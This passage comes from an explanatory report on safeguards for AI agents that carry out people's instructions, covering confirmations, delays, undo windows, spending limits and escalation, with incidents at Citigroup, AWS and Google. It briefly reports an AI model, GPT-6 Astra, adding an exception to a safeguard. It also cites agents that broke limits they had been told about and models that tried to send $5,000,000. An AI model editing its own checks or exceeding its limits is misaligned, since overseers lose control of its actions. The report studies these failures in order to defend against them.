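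The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for private data, where it would have blocked two unrequested actions and nothing useful, though they couldn't have known that in advance. But the "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the user's tasks required.

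Yan can't say why people with rules approved more. They may have assumed the rules were already protecting them. Some of the approvals may not have been errors, since a traveller might be glad of $12 insurance she hadn't asked for. Yan also assigned all the later recruits to the rules group, though the result was similar among earlier recruits.

With the automated check, the language model referred all 7 unrequested actions to the user, so the 53.9% measures people's decisions, not the model's. These people answered 10 questions instead of 18 but were no stricter. Asking less often may still help over weeks, as the research on habituation suggests, but it made no visible difference in a session of about eleven minutes.

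Yan suggests that software could notice repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. Salerno and colleagues are wary of treating repeated approvals as a preference, because the approvals may reflect only fatigue or a deadline. If the manager has approved Marlow's last thirty payments without reading them, a rule based on those approvals would make her inattention permanent. Yan's proposal requires the user to confirm the new rule, however, so the manager would have one more chance to think about it.

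### Questioning a person's own instruction

In these studies of AI agents, people were reviewing actions the agent proposed, not instructions they had given themselves. Anthropic's testers hadn't asked for the dangerous command, and Yan's participants hadn't asked for the lounge pass. Zhong and colleagues left out every report in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

An automated check like auto mode would be less useful for the $500,000 payment, because it largely checks whether the user authorized an action, and the manager did authorize this one. It would have to compare the order with the company's past payments and documents, a different task from the one Anthropic tested.

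The browser warnings are a closer comparison, even though they are much older. Someone chooses to click a link, and the browser interrupts with a reason to doubt that choice. People obeyed between 77% and 93% of the malware warnings, which is far better than Anthropic's testers did. They learned something new from the warning, as the manager does if the agent says it can find only a quotation. But abandoning a web page does little harm, whereas a manager who abandons a payment may still have a supplier waiting for it.

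There are other reasons to expect the manager to do better than the testers. She knows what the payment is for, she doesn't have to decipher a shell command, and her own company's money is at stake. If the agent rarely interrupts her, its question will also be unexpected, and most of the practitioners say they pay more attention to unexpected questions.

The person being asked has already made up her mind. Even if the question is rare, she may be habituated to it, because she dismisses other boxes on her screen all day. In an online experiment, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (*The Fog of Warnings*, 2019) found that habituation to a frequent, harmless notification carried over to a security warning that people saw only once, because the two were similar and not because people were tired. A later paper with the same title (2025) reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study in which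 the effect weakened if the warning looked different or required a different kind of response. A question about an unusual payment therefore shouldn't appear in the same box as routine approvals, with the same button in the same place. Asking for an invoice number already makes the response different.

It is harder to say how rare the questions need to be. In the invented company with 10,000 payment instructions, the detector flagged about 509, of which only 9 were wrong. If those instructions cover a year, the manager gets about two questions per working day and finds a real error roughly once every six weeks. The students in the app experiment became careless even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day, so two a day may well be too many, especially when nearly all are false alarms. A stricter threshold that cut this to one question a week would miss more of the wrong payments, but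 the manager would be more likely to read the questions she did get.

None of these experiments shows where the best balance lies, but a company can collect some evidence itself. If the manager has approved the last hundred requests without changing anything, either the agent is asking too often or she has stopped reading. With her agreement, the company could find out which by using Anthropic's method and occasionally putting a wrong amount in a confirmation message that can't trigger a payment.

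## Delays, cooling-off periods and time to undo

A confirmation depends on the manager paying attention when the agent asks. A cooling-off delay gives her more time and lets other people step in. If the agent schedules the $500,000 for noon tomorrow, she can still stop it in the morning, and so can a colleague who hears about it. But the delay helps only if somebody notices a problem or reconsiders before it ends.

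| What may happen during the wait | Instructions it can stop |
|---|---|
| The person notices what she typed | Slips and lapses |
| A strong impulse passes | Orders she gave in anger or panic, including some malicious ones |
| Somebody else finds out | Mistakes, stolen accounts and planted instructions, and a hostile manager's orders if her colleagues hear of them |

A delay can come before or after the action. An email program with an "undo send" button holds each message for a few seconds before sending it. A recycle bin removes a file at once but keeps a copy for a while. This second arrangement, an undo window, can help with errors whatever their cause, and it doesn't hold up proper instructions.

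### A pause of 2.5 seconds

Even a delay of a few seconds may help with slips. Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, studied five New York emergency departments where a box appeared whenever a doctor began entering orders. The doctor had to wait at least 2.5 seconds and then confirm the patient's identity.

Wrong-patient orders immediately fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The reduction remained when Green and colleagues used hospital inpatients as a comparison group, so a general improvement at the hospitals is a less likely explanation. Two years later, the rate was still 24.8% below its original level. If nothing else changed, habituation removed only about a sixth of the benefit, which is encouraging given the research on browser warnings.

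The study can't show how much the pause itself contributed, because every doctor who had to wait also had to check the patient's identity. The 30% is nearly twice the reduction from the single-click box in Adelman's trial, but the hospitals and study designs were different. Like Adelman, Green and colleagues counted only errors that doctors noticed and corrected soon afterwards.

Doctors looked at the box for 4.2 seconds on average. Those who then reported having the wrong patient looked for 4.9 seconds, so noticing the slip took less than a second longer. Preventing each error took 1.5 hours of doctors' time, or about 1,300 viewings of the box.

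Like the doctors, the manager would be checking her own intentions, so a short pause could help her spot two extra zeros, provided the amount is on the screen. It would do little to catch a misread quote.

### Banks that hold payments

Since October 2024, banks in the UK have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days. The rules target scams in which a criminal tricks people into sending money themselves. The customer means to pay but believes something false about the recipient. A Treasury minister said the extra time would help banks "break the fraudster's spell", as EMM Legal reports.

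The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explains the rules for delaying a payment in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). A bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect dishonesty by someone other than the customer, and must establish them by the end of the next business day. The FCA stresses that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious and is at first only a reason to enquire further.

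The bank must tell the customer about the hold, the reason for it and anything it needs from her. It may use the time only to contact her or others who could help, such as the police or the recipient's bank, and it must release the payment as soon as it is satisfied. The money stays in her account, but she can't spend it. If the delay leaves her owing interest or late-payment charges, the bank must cover them, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

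This is much closer to the $500,000 payment than a person approving an agent's actions is, because the bank is questioning its own customer's order. The FCA's rules also show how to keep a long delay from becoming a burden, because four days is only the maximum and a customer who can answer the bank's questions may get her payment released the same afternoon.

It is harder to say whether the holds reduce fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that losses to scams on the UK's main instant payment system were about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023. But the evaluation covered two other policies, chiefly a requirement to reimburse victims that began in the same month as the holds. The largest falls came at the banks with the most fraud, which had the most to gain from preventing it, so Frontier Economics concluded that the reimbursement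 requirement was a key cause. The holds may have contributed, but these figures don't isolate their effect.

Some fraud may also have moved to international payments, which the reimbursement requirement doesn't cover. Losses to international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. People can also get around holds. Respondents to the FCA's consultation warned that a victim who trusts the fraudster may pay through another bank, and the FCA made clear that a bank may use the delay to talk the victim out of paying. A manager whose agent holds a payment could likewise log in to the bank and send the money herself, so the agent needs to tell her why it is waiting.

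### Waiting periods for handguns

Some US states make people wait, typically for two to seven days, between buying a handgun and receiving it. The delay is meant to give anger or a suicidal impulse time to pass. Asking buyers to confirm the purchase would achieve little, because they already know what they have ordered.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, examined every change to state waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014. They compared changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with changes elsewhere, and found 17% fewer gun homicides with a waiting period. They found the same reduction when they studied a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states from 1994 to 1998. Homicides without guns didn't change significantly, so there was no sign that people switched to other weapons.

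The evidence on suicide is less consistent. Luca and colleagues found 7% to 11% fewer gun suicides, but the effect disappeared when they allowed for each state's existing trend and for economic and demographic changes. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found that gun suicides fell by 12% after states adopted waiting periods and rose by 4.5% after states repealed them. Longer waits had larger effects. However, suicides by other methods also rose by 12.6% after repeal. A delay in buying guns can't easily explain that, so something else was probably changing in those states too.

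RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) finds moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides. The effect on recent buyers may be larger than the effect on the whole population, because a waiting period doesn't affect access to guns people already own.

Waiting periods work less well where people can avoid them. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026) summarizes a study by Arnold and Priestley, who found the largest effects in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period.

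The handgun evidence has little bearing on the $500,000 supplier payment, because few people order such a payment in a rage. It is more relevant to an employee who, just after a furious argument, tells an agent to delete the team's project or email a resignation to every client. She would confirm either order on the spot but might cancel it the next morning. The handgun studies make that plausible, though they can't show how often it would happen.

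### How long to wait

A longer delay catches more errors but also holds up more proper instructions. As before, let *p* be the chance that an instruction is wrong and *L* the loss if the agent carries out a wrong one. Suppose that people discover errors at a steady rate of *r* per hour, and that each hour of waiting costs *c* if the instruction is proper. The chance that an error is still undiscovered after *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), so the expected cost of waiting *T* hours is

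*pL* e^(−*rT*) + (1 − *p*)*cT*

The agent should stop waiting when the cost of a little more delay equals the loss it would prevent, which happens when *rpL* e^(−*rT*) = (1 − *p*)*c*. The best wait is therefore

*T* = (1/*r*) ln(*rpL* / ((1 − *p*)*c*))

If *rpL* is no greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, the agent shouldn't wait at all.

With invented values of 1% for *p*, $1,000,000 for *L*, 0.5 for *r* and $100 for *c*, the best wait is about 7.8 hours. By then people will have discovered 98% of the errors, and the expected cost will have fallen from $10,000 to $975. The next table changes only the rate of discovery.

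| Errors discovered per hour (*r*) | Average time to discovery | Best wait | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 minutes | 2.7 hours | $312 |
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 7.8 hours | $975 |
| 0.1 | 10 hours | 23.1 hours | $3,280 |
| 0.02 | 50 hours | 35.2 hours | $8,431 |
| 0.01 | 100 hours | 1.0 hour | $10,000 |

As discovery slows, the best wait grows to a maximum of about 37 hours and then falls rapidly to zero. If nobody is watching, as when a company delays its agent's payments without telling anyone about them, *r* is zero and any delay only raises the expected cost. Waiting 7.8 hours would raise it from $10,000 to $10,777.

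The $500,000 payment has a 2% chance of being wrong, so with the same *r* and *c* its best wait is almost the same, at 7.9 hours. But only hours when somebody might notice an error should count. If the order arrives at 3 pm and the office is open from 9 to 5, a wait of 7.9 hours ends just before 11 pm and includes only two working hours. At 0.5 discoveries per working hour, the chance of catching an error would be 63%. Waiting until noon the next day gives five working hours and raises the chance to 92%.

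Assuming a steady rate of discovery is also a simplification. People notice many of their slips quickly or not at all, and the manager may never realise that she misread a quote unless a colleague sees the payment. If a fifth of the errors in the million-dollar example would never be noticed in time, the best wait would fall only slightly, to 7.4 hours, but the expected cost would triple to about $2,930. Waiting longer would not catch these errors, so the company would do better to tell someone else about the payment.

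### Undo windows and staged actions

An undo window costs little per hour because a proper instruction takes effect immediately. Suppose the million-dollar instruction is to delete a database, and keeping a copy costs 10 cents an hour. If an error takes 100 hours to discover on average, a plain delay is useless, as the last row of the table shows. With the copy, the best window is about 29 days, and the expected cost falls from $10,000 to about $78. This is a strong reason to make deletions recoverable for weeks instead of delaying them, as long as restoring the copy undoes the harm.

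Often it doesn't. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three conditions for restoring things exactly:

- There must be a full record of how things were before.
- Whoever is undoing the action must be able to put things back without another person's help.
- No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

Most emails can't truly be undone, because they fail the third condition. A payment to a thief usually fails the second, because the company can't simply take the money back.

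Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use by how well their effects can be reversed. Only 31 qualified as exactly reversible, while 154 fell into the two classes that are hardest to reverse. These were draft ratings, and the count of 31 may be too high. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools with an AI's help, including all 31, he approved the "exactly reversible" rating for only two. Some of the disagreement comes from differences over what counts as an outsider seeing a change.

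Undoing an action can also cause new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file from a saved copy erased changes someone made after the agent's edit. A more careful method merged the two versions when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes for a person to sort out. The longer an undo window stays open, the more later work may depend on the error.

Several recent systems help agents recover. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns an agent and its working environment to an earlier checkpoint, while keeping a memory of what went wrong. *POLAR* (2026) describes an older design, SagaLLM, that plans a compensating action for each step and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. But these designs mostly handle the agent's own failures. If the manager orders a $500,000 payment and the agent sends it, the task has succeeded, so nothing triggers the recovery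 unless somebody realises that the order was wrong.

For actions that can't be undone, software can hold back the final step. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's reversible changes in a separate copy and puts outgoing actions, such as emails, in an outbox. It checks the whole sequence before it applies the changes or releases anything. A reviewer can see the combined result, as with the YoloFS system for files, but this system also covers actions that leave the computer. A payment could stay in such an outbox until noon the next day while the agent continues other work.

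Carrying out an instruction gradually gives people a similar chance. In 2022, a Citigroup trader was able to cancel most of a huge mistaken order because the software had not finished selling.

### When the wait ends without an answer

If nobody replies by noon, the agent has to either pay or cancel. Silence is reassuring only if somebody would have objected to an error. In the million-dollar example, if people discover errors at a rate of 0.5 per hour, 7.8 hours of silence cuts the chance that the instruction is wrong from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000, but the chance is still 1 in 100 if the notice went to an inbox nobody reads.

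So the agent should proceed without a reply only when it has good reason to think that a suitable person saw the notice, or when the stakes are low. For Marlow's usual $5,000 bill, refusing would do far more harm than paying, so the agent should pay even if nobody answers. For the $500,000, refusing and paying would do nearly equal harm, so the recent change of bank details is enough reason to cancel, and the manager can always repeat the order.

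The notice also has to reach someone other than a possible attacker. A thief who controls the manager's account will see any message in the chat and stay quiet until the deadline. As with a confirmation, the agent should use contact details from before any recent change, and it could also notify the bookkeeper. The FCA tells banks to explain a hold to the customer unless they come to suspect that she is part of the fraud. An agent that suspects the manager has the same reason not to rely on her. Cancelling should be easier than shortening the wait, because a needless cancellation usually does less harm than a fraudulent payment.

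### Urgent requests

A rigid delay can hurt people when an instruction is urgent. In one hospital trial, an alert that doctors could barely override delayed treatment that patients needed. Hospitals usually have pharmacists review drug orders before anyone gives the drug, but *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* notes an exception for critically ill patients who might come to harm while waiting. The exception depends on the patient's condition, which other staff can see.

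A claim of urgency doesn't help the agent verify an instruction, because an honest manager with a deadline and a thief trying to move money before anyone notices could both make it. If the agent skips the delay whenever someone claims to be in a hurry, competent attackers will make that claim.

In the formula, real urgency raises *c*. If waiting costs $1,000 an hour instead of $100, the best wait in the million-dollar example falls from 7.8 hours to 3.2. But a claim of urgency is also evidence about *p*. If such claims are ten times as common in wrong instructions as in proper ones, the higher *p* exactly offsets the higher *c*, and the best wait is 7.8 hours again. Nobody has measured that ratio for instructions to agents, so a company would have to estimate it from its own records.

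A better way to handle urgency is to check faster. UK banks already do this by ending a hold as soon as they have the answers they need. If the manager says Marlow must have the money by 5 pm, the agent can look for that deadline in the contract and ask her to ring Marlow on the number the company has always used. Insisting that the payment is urgent doesn't get a thief past these checks, and an honest manager can complete them in ten minutes.

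## Limits on size and speed

Unlike a delay, a limit on size can help even if nobody notices the error in time. With a cap of $20,000 a day, the order to pay Marlow $500,000 can cost the company at most $20,000 on the first day, whether the manager made a slip, misread a quote or had her password stolen.

A magnitude cap of *C* keeps the loss to at most *C*. A rate limit of *R* per hour keeps it to at most *R* × *T*, where *T* is the number of hours until somebody discovers the error and stops the agent. With a limit of $1,000 an hour, an error that continues for six hours costs at most $6,000.

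Neither formula includes the chance that the instruction is wrong or the reason it might be. Limits are therefore most useful where agents judge badly. But they also block proper instructions, and they don't stop wrong ones that are too small to reach them, such as a thief's request for $6,000.

The limit also has to be on whatever causes the harm. An agent limited to twenty emails an hour can still disclose every customer's medical records in a single email.

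### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On the morning of May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade, but entered an order for $444 billion. Two British regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) trace the order almost minute by minute.

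The order screen had one field for the sale's dollar value and another for the number of units of a share index, each worth about $7,684. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units by mistake.

A missing price feed then hid the mistake. The trader checked the order's size in a field that multiplied the units by the index price. Without the feed, the software used a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the screen showed the true total.

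At 8:56, a box appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 warnings concerned hard limits and the rest soft ones. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click, without reading the full list. One soft warning came from a $100 million limit on the whole basket of shares, but it was at the bottom of the list and gave no total because price data was missing.

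Two hard limits, $2 billion and 200 million shares, applied to each stock separately and removed 58 of the 349 stocks from the order. A final confirmation box then showed the value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

Most of this went to an algorithm that splits large orders into small pieces and sells them over the day. At 9:07, the trader checked a separate risk screen, expecting a positive position of about $1.1 billion, and saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10, 14 minutes after the selling began. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. The firm lost $48 million.

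| Stage | What happened | Amount stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Soft limits | The trader overrode them | None |
| Hard limits on each stock | They removed 58 stocks | $248 billion |
| Final confirmation | The trader clicked OK | None |
| Missing data and markets closed for a holiday | Seven more stocks dropped out | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during selling | They halted 242 stocks | $163 billion |
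| Cancellation by the trader | It stopped whatever was still for sale | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | | $1.4 billion |

The warnings and the confirmation did not stop any of the order, even though the last box showed a total more than 3,000 times too large. Traders who see such boxes all day may stop reading them. The hard limits stopped more than half of the order, but they applied to each stock when they should have applied to the total. A limit of $2 billion on each of 349 stocks allows a total of $698 billion, which is more than the trader entered.

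Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled every order and prevented the incident. The New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The London desk added the same limit eleven days after the incident. Citigroup also cut the limit on each stock to $250 million, but that change alone would still have let through up to $73 billion of orders in the 291 stocks that passed the original limits.

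The $4 billion limit is 69 times the size of the order the trader wanted. A hard limit can therefore be loose enough to allow ordinary work and still stop an error of this kind, although the $4 billion limit would not stop an order 50 times too large.

The FCA adds that a basket limit reduces the risk of deliberate abuse of the system. A dishonest trader could have clicked through the 711 warnings just as easily.

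The selling algorithm worked like a rate limit, though it was designed to spread trades over the day and not as a safety device. It sold about $100 million a minute for 14 minutes. If the trader had noticed after five minutes, the firm would have sold roughly $500 million. The PRA's figures suggest that most of the 242 suspensions came from an actual limit on how fast the software could send order messages. Staff who were supposed to watch for trouble didn't pass on the alerts, so how soon the error was discovered depended on when the trader happened to look at another screen.

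### Two accidents in computing

On February 28, 2017, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, was investigating a slow billing system. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* says the engineer was authorized and was following an established procedure. The engineer ran a command to remove a few servers but entered one input incorrectly and removed many more.

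Those servers supported two other parts of S3, a service that stores data for many websites and companies. One tracked where every object was stored, and the other allocated space for new ones. Both needed a full restart, which Amazon hadn't done in its larger regions for years. S3 took more than four hours to return to normal.

AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take part of the system below the minimum capacity it needs. The minimum is useful because it limits the result, whatever the size of the command. If two engineers each removed a reasonable number of servers at the same time, the minimum would stop the combined removal from going too far, which a cap on each command would not do.

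Google's *Emergency Response* describes an accident that began with a proper request. During a test, engineers twice requested the shutdown of the same small site. On the second request, the automation looked up which machines to erase and got an empty result. It passed this to a database that treated an empty filter as "all machines", and the system began erasing the disks of every machine at every site of that type in the world.

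The erasure took less than an hour. Engineers switched off the automation and moved traffic to larger sites, so users mostly noticed slower responses. Engineers needed three days to restore most of the lost capacity. A cap on the number of items erased at once would catch both this error and the deletion order that left out "for accounts closed before 2020".

*Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes what appears to be the same accident and a second one at Google. In the second, a script for retiring old network switches selected all the devices that distributed incoming traffic, because the data it relied on had changed. The two accidents had completely different causes, but in both, automation acted on far too many machines at once. Perot and Schulman therefore recommend one central check rather than trying to fix every program that might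 go wrong.

Google has run such a service since 2009. Before a program acts on a machine, it sends the service a request specifying the machine and the action. The service returns a yes or no with a reason. It can apply several kinds of rule.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Rate limit | Retire at most 1% of a data centre's traffic-distributing devices per hour |
| Limit on simultaneous actions | Restart at most 5% of a data centre's content-delivery machines at a time |
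| Required condition | Restart a machine only if no virtual machines are running on it |
| Health check | Make no change that affects web search if its engineers have just had an alarm |
| Automatic brake | Stop upgrading switches if recent upgrades broke any |

At 1% an hour, retiring everything would take more than four days. Google lost all the machines in an hour, but if the same limit had applied to disk erasure, it would have lost only about 1% of them in that time. The automatic brake shortens the other part of the formula, the time to discovery, by stopping the work at the first signs of damage without waiting for a person.

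In a third accident, a faulty configuration made Google's systems crash repeatedly. Google thinks a limit on how quickly the affected system sent out full updates may have prevented a complete outage. An engineer reversed the change within five minutes, partly by luck, after seeing colleagues complain.

### Budgets for AI agents

The Citigroup and Amazon accidents both began with a person's slip, so they resemble the case of a manager who types two extra zeros. In the best experiment with AI agents, however, the agents themselves made the errors.

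In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had agents play the Beer Game, a classroom simulation in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each decide every week how much to order. Deliveries typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees customer demand. A player who runs out of stock tends to panic and order too much. The next player up the chain mistakes this for a jump in demand and orders even more.

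The researchers then gave each agent a fixed budget and blocked any order that exceeded its remaining funds. Total costs fell by 25% with GPT-5 mini, 39% with GPT-4o mini and 41% with Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% with Qwen-3 4B, which was already the best player. The budget also made Llama's results more consistent across games.

Asking the same model repeatedly didn't have this benefit. When Long and colleagues used the most common of 10 or even 100 answers, orders still varied widely between games. They concluded that the model had a poor ordering strategy and that extra answers only repeated it. A budget limits the damage from a poor strategy even if nobody corrects the strategy.

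Two other models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Agents can therefore break limits they have been told about, so separate software has to enforce any hard limit.

All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The agents placed the excessive orders without being asked to, but the same budget would also block a manager's $500,000 instruction, because the software compares the amount with the available funds regardless of who chose it. The savings of 25% to 41% come from restraining panic buying in a game, so a company can't use them to predict what it would save by limiting its managers' instructions.

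*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes limits for agents that manage computer systems, assuming that an attacker already controls the agent completely. They include rate limits, budgets, and circuit breakers that cut off an agent when something goes wrong. The server that carries out the changes would also block an agent from deleting a service or reducing it to zero running copies, even if an attacker had stolen the agent's credentials and bypassed its usual tools. The paper reports no measurements.

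For an agent that pays bills, a company can set a daily maximum at the bank or in the payment software, or give the agent its own account and top it up each week. An account balance is a hard limit, and in the AgentAbstain tests it was the only thing that stopped three models from sending $5,000,000.

The company may need limits over more than one period. A cap of $20,000 a day still allows $600,000 in a 30-day month, so a second cap, for example $60,000 a month, would limit the loss from a slow theft that nobody notices. If the daily cap resets at midnight, the agent can send $20,000 just before midnight and another $20,000 just after. Applying the cap to the total sent in the previous 24 hours prevents this.

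### Setting a limit from past instructions

Lowering a limit reduces the money at risk but blocks more legitimate instructions. Past records show how many legitimate instructions each possible limit would have blocked.

The invented company with 10,000 payment instructions a year wants to limit how much the agent can send any one supplier in a day. Payments above the limit will need the owner's approval, which costs $50 each time. The company assumes that once every ten years, on average, a thief will discover the limit and steal exactly that amount. Without a limit, the thief would take $500,000.

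| Daily limit per supplier | Proper payments blocked per year | Cost of approvals | Average theft per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1,200 | $60,000 | $500 | $60,500 |
| $20,000 | 150 | $7,500 | $2,000 | $9,500 |
| $50,000 | 30 | $1,500 | $5,000 | $6,500 |
| $100,000 | 8 | $400 | $10,000 | $10,400 |
| None | 0 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The best of these limits is $50,000. Lowering it to $20,000 would save $3,000 a year in theft but add 120 approvals, which would cost $6,000. Either limit is much better than none, so the company can get most of the benefit without precise figures.

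The best limit also depends on how quickly somebody would discover a theft. If the thief could take the full amount on three days in a row, the average theft would triple. The best limit would then be $20,000, with a total cost of $13,500, compared with $16,500 for the $50,000 limit. Faster discovery allows a higher limit, so the owner has to give fewer approvals.

A single limit for all suppliers would be too high for some and too low for others. For Marlow, $50,000 is ten times the usual bill, while a builder might exceed it every month. The company could base each supplier's limit on its past bills, but a limit equal to the largest one would be too low. If bills vary at random with no trend, the chance that the next one will be larger than all *n* earlier ones is 1/(*n* + 1). With two years of monthly bills, that is 1 in 25, so a company with 200 such suppliers would block about eight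 proper payments a month.

A limit of three times the largest past bill would be more practical. If Marlow has never charged more than $6,000, its limit would be $18,000. A new supplier has no history, so the agent would need a low starting limit for it. Someone should also check the largest past payments by hand, because an unnoticed error would raise the limit permanently.

### How limits fail

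Limits tend to loosen over time. Citigroup's trading software suspended sales of a stock if its price moved too far after the order. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, the firm raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it for two years. On the day of the $444 billion order, this control suspended sales of only eight stocks, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have stopped more, and the firm restored it four days after the order.

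Google's central service deals with this by making exceptions temporary. Engineers can relax a rule, for instance to install an urgent security fix faster, but each exception has a maximum duration and expires automatically, according to Perot and Schulman.

A limit's strength also depends on who can change it. The PRA found that Citigroup traders had changed the maximum order size in another system 985 times in about a year without the required approval. If the person a limit is meant to restrain can raise it without anyone else's approval, the limit is effectively soft. The same applies to an agent that can edit its own settings, as GPT-6 Astra did when it added an exception to a safeguard.

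Some limits are stated but not enforced. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, describe software that limits how many attempts an agent makes at a task and how much it spends on computing. When they checked their own work, they found six cases where they had stated a limit but nothing enforced it. A company can test whether a payment limit is enforced by having the agent request a payment just over the limit to an account the company owns.

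A limit on each action can miss many small actions that add up. A thief who can't send $500,000 to one supplier might send $25,000 to each of twenty invented ones, so the company also needs a cap on the total. Small actions can also add up to a problem when nobody intends harm. Podala Narasimha gives the example of an agent that tries to repair a service by restarting it endlessly, which is unreasonable even though each restart is reasonable on its own.

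Separate limits on each agent don't cap what several agents can spend together. Ten agents that may each spend $20,000 a day can take $200,000 a day from one account. A shared limit solves this only if the software reserves the money before each payment. Otherwise two agents may check at the same moment, both see that $15,000 is left, and both spend it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a related result about agents that can send work back to an earlier stage for repair. Each repair gives the stages a fresh set of attempts. If every stage has its own repair allowance, two stages can send work back and forth forever while both still have repairs left. With one shared allowance of *R* repairs, the total number of attempts can't exceed *R* + 1 times the number allowed in a single pass. Three stages with four attempts each and two shared repairs can make at most 36 attempts.

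Trading agents can each stay within their own limits while the risk that they suffer large losses together grows. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) simulated two agents with invented data and found that this risk rose from 39.2% to 79.3% when they crowded into the same trades. A shared limit could reduce this risk, but no company can set one for its competitors.

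### When half an action is worse than none

A limit can also do harm by stopping a job partway. In May 2018, a client asked the same Citigroup firm to help move a large shareholding from another bank. The firm had to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price, so the two orders would cancel out.

The stock exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit. Staff at first noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and got the first part, for 2,000,000 shares, into the closing auction. The second part and the matching sale missed it. Buying so many shares without selling any pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million, according to the PRA. If the whole trade had failed, the client would probably have had to wait a day.

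Computer systems have the same problem. Google notes that a software update can fail halfway through and leave a group of machines in an inconsistent state. An agent moving customer records could hit its limit after deleting some of the old copies but before writing the new ones.

The software should add up the whole job and compare the total with the limit before taking the first step. A limit on the whole basket of stocks, which Citigroup lacked, would have done this and cancelled the entire order. Citigroup's limits on individual stocks removed some stocks and let the rest through, which would have left even a proper order unbalanced.

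Doing part of a job is safer when each part makes sense by itself. If a limit stops the agent after it has paid 12 of 40 suppliers, those 12 payments are still correct. But sending $20,000 towards a real $500,000 bill for machinery may not get the machinery delivered, so the agent should hold the entire payment until someone authorized to exceed the limit decides.

Sometimes an agent can't know in advance how large a job will be and has to stop partway through. Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of the budget so that an agent that reaches its limit can still write a handover note. For the supplier payments, the note would list the 12 that have gone out and the 28 that haven't, so that whoever takes over doesn't pay anyone twice.

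## Passing the decision to another person

An agent has to pass a payment that exceeds a hard limit to someone authorized to approve it. It may also need a second person when no limit applies, because a manager who has misread a quote will probably confirm the payment if asked, and so will a thief using her account.

The second person is useful only if she knows something the manager doesn't, or can find it out. The agent must reach her through a channel that a thief using the manager's account can't answer, and she must be free to say no. A bookkeeper who reports to the manager may know that Marlow has sent no invoice and still let the payment through. In Hawaii, other officers knew it was only a drill, but the missile alert could be sent without their approval.

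| Whom the agent contacts | Two extra zeros | Misread quote | Thief in the manager's account | Dishonest manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager, in the chat | Often caught | Rarely caught | Missed | Missed |
| The manager, on her old phone number | Often caught | Rarely caught | Caught | Missed |
| Marlow, on its old phone number | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught, unless someone at Marlow is helping her |
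| The company's owner | Caught if she knows the usual bill | Caught if she looks for an invoice | Caught if she speaks to the manager | Caught if she checks the documents herself |

Marlow is the best informed, because it knows what it has billed. A common defence against payment fraud is the call-back, which means ringing a supplier on a number the company already had. This fails if the thief changed Marlow's phone number along with its bank details, so the number should come from an old contract. The caller should ask what the company owes without mentioning $500,000, since a dishonest supplier might agree to that figure.

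### A block that a phone call could lift

A hospital trial in Philadelphia shows how much a compulsory second opinion can change and what harm it can do. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe how their team tried to stop doctors from combining warfarin with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because the combination makes bleeding much more likely.

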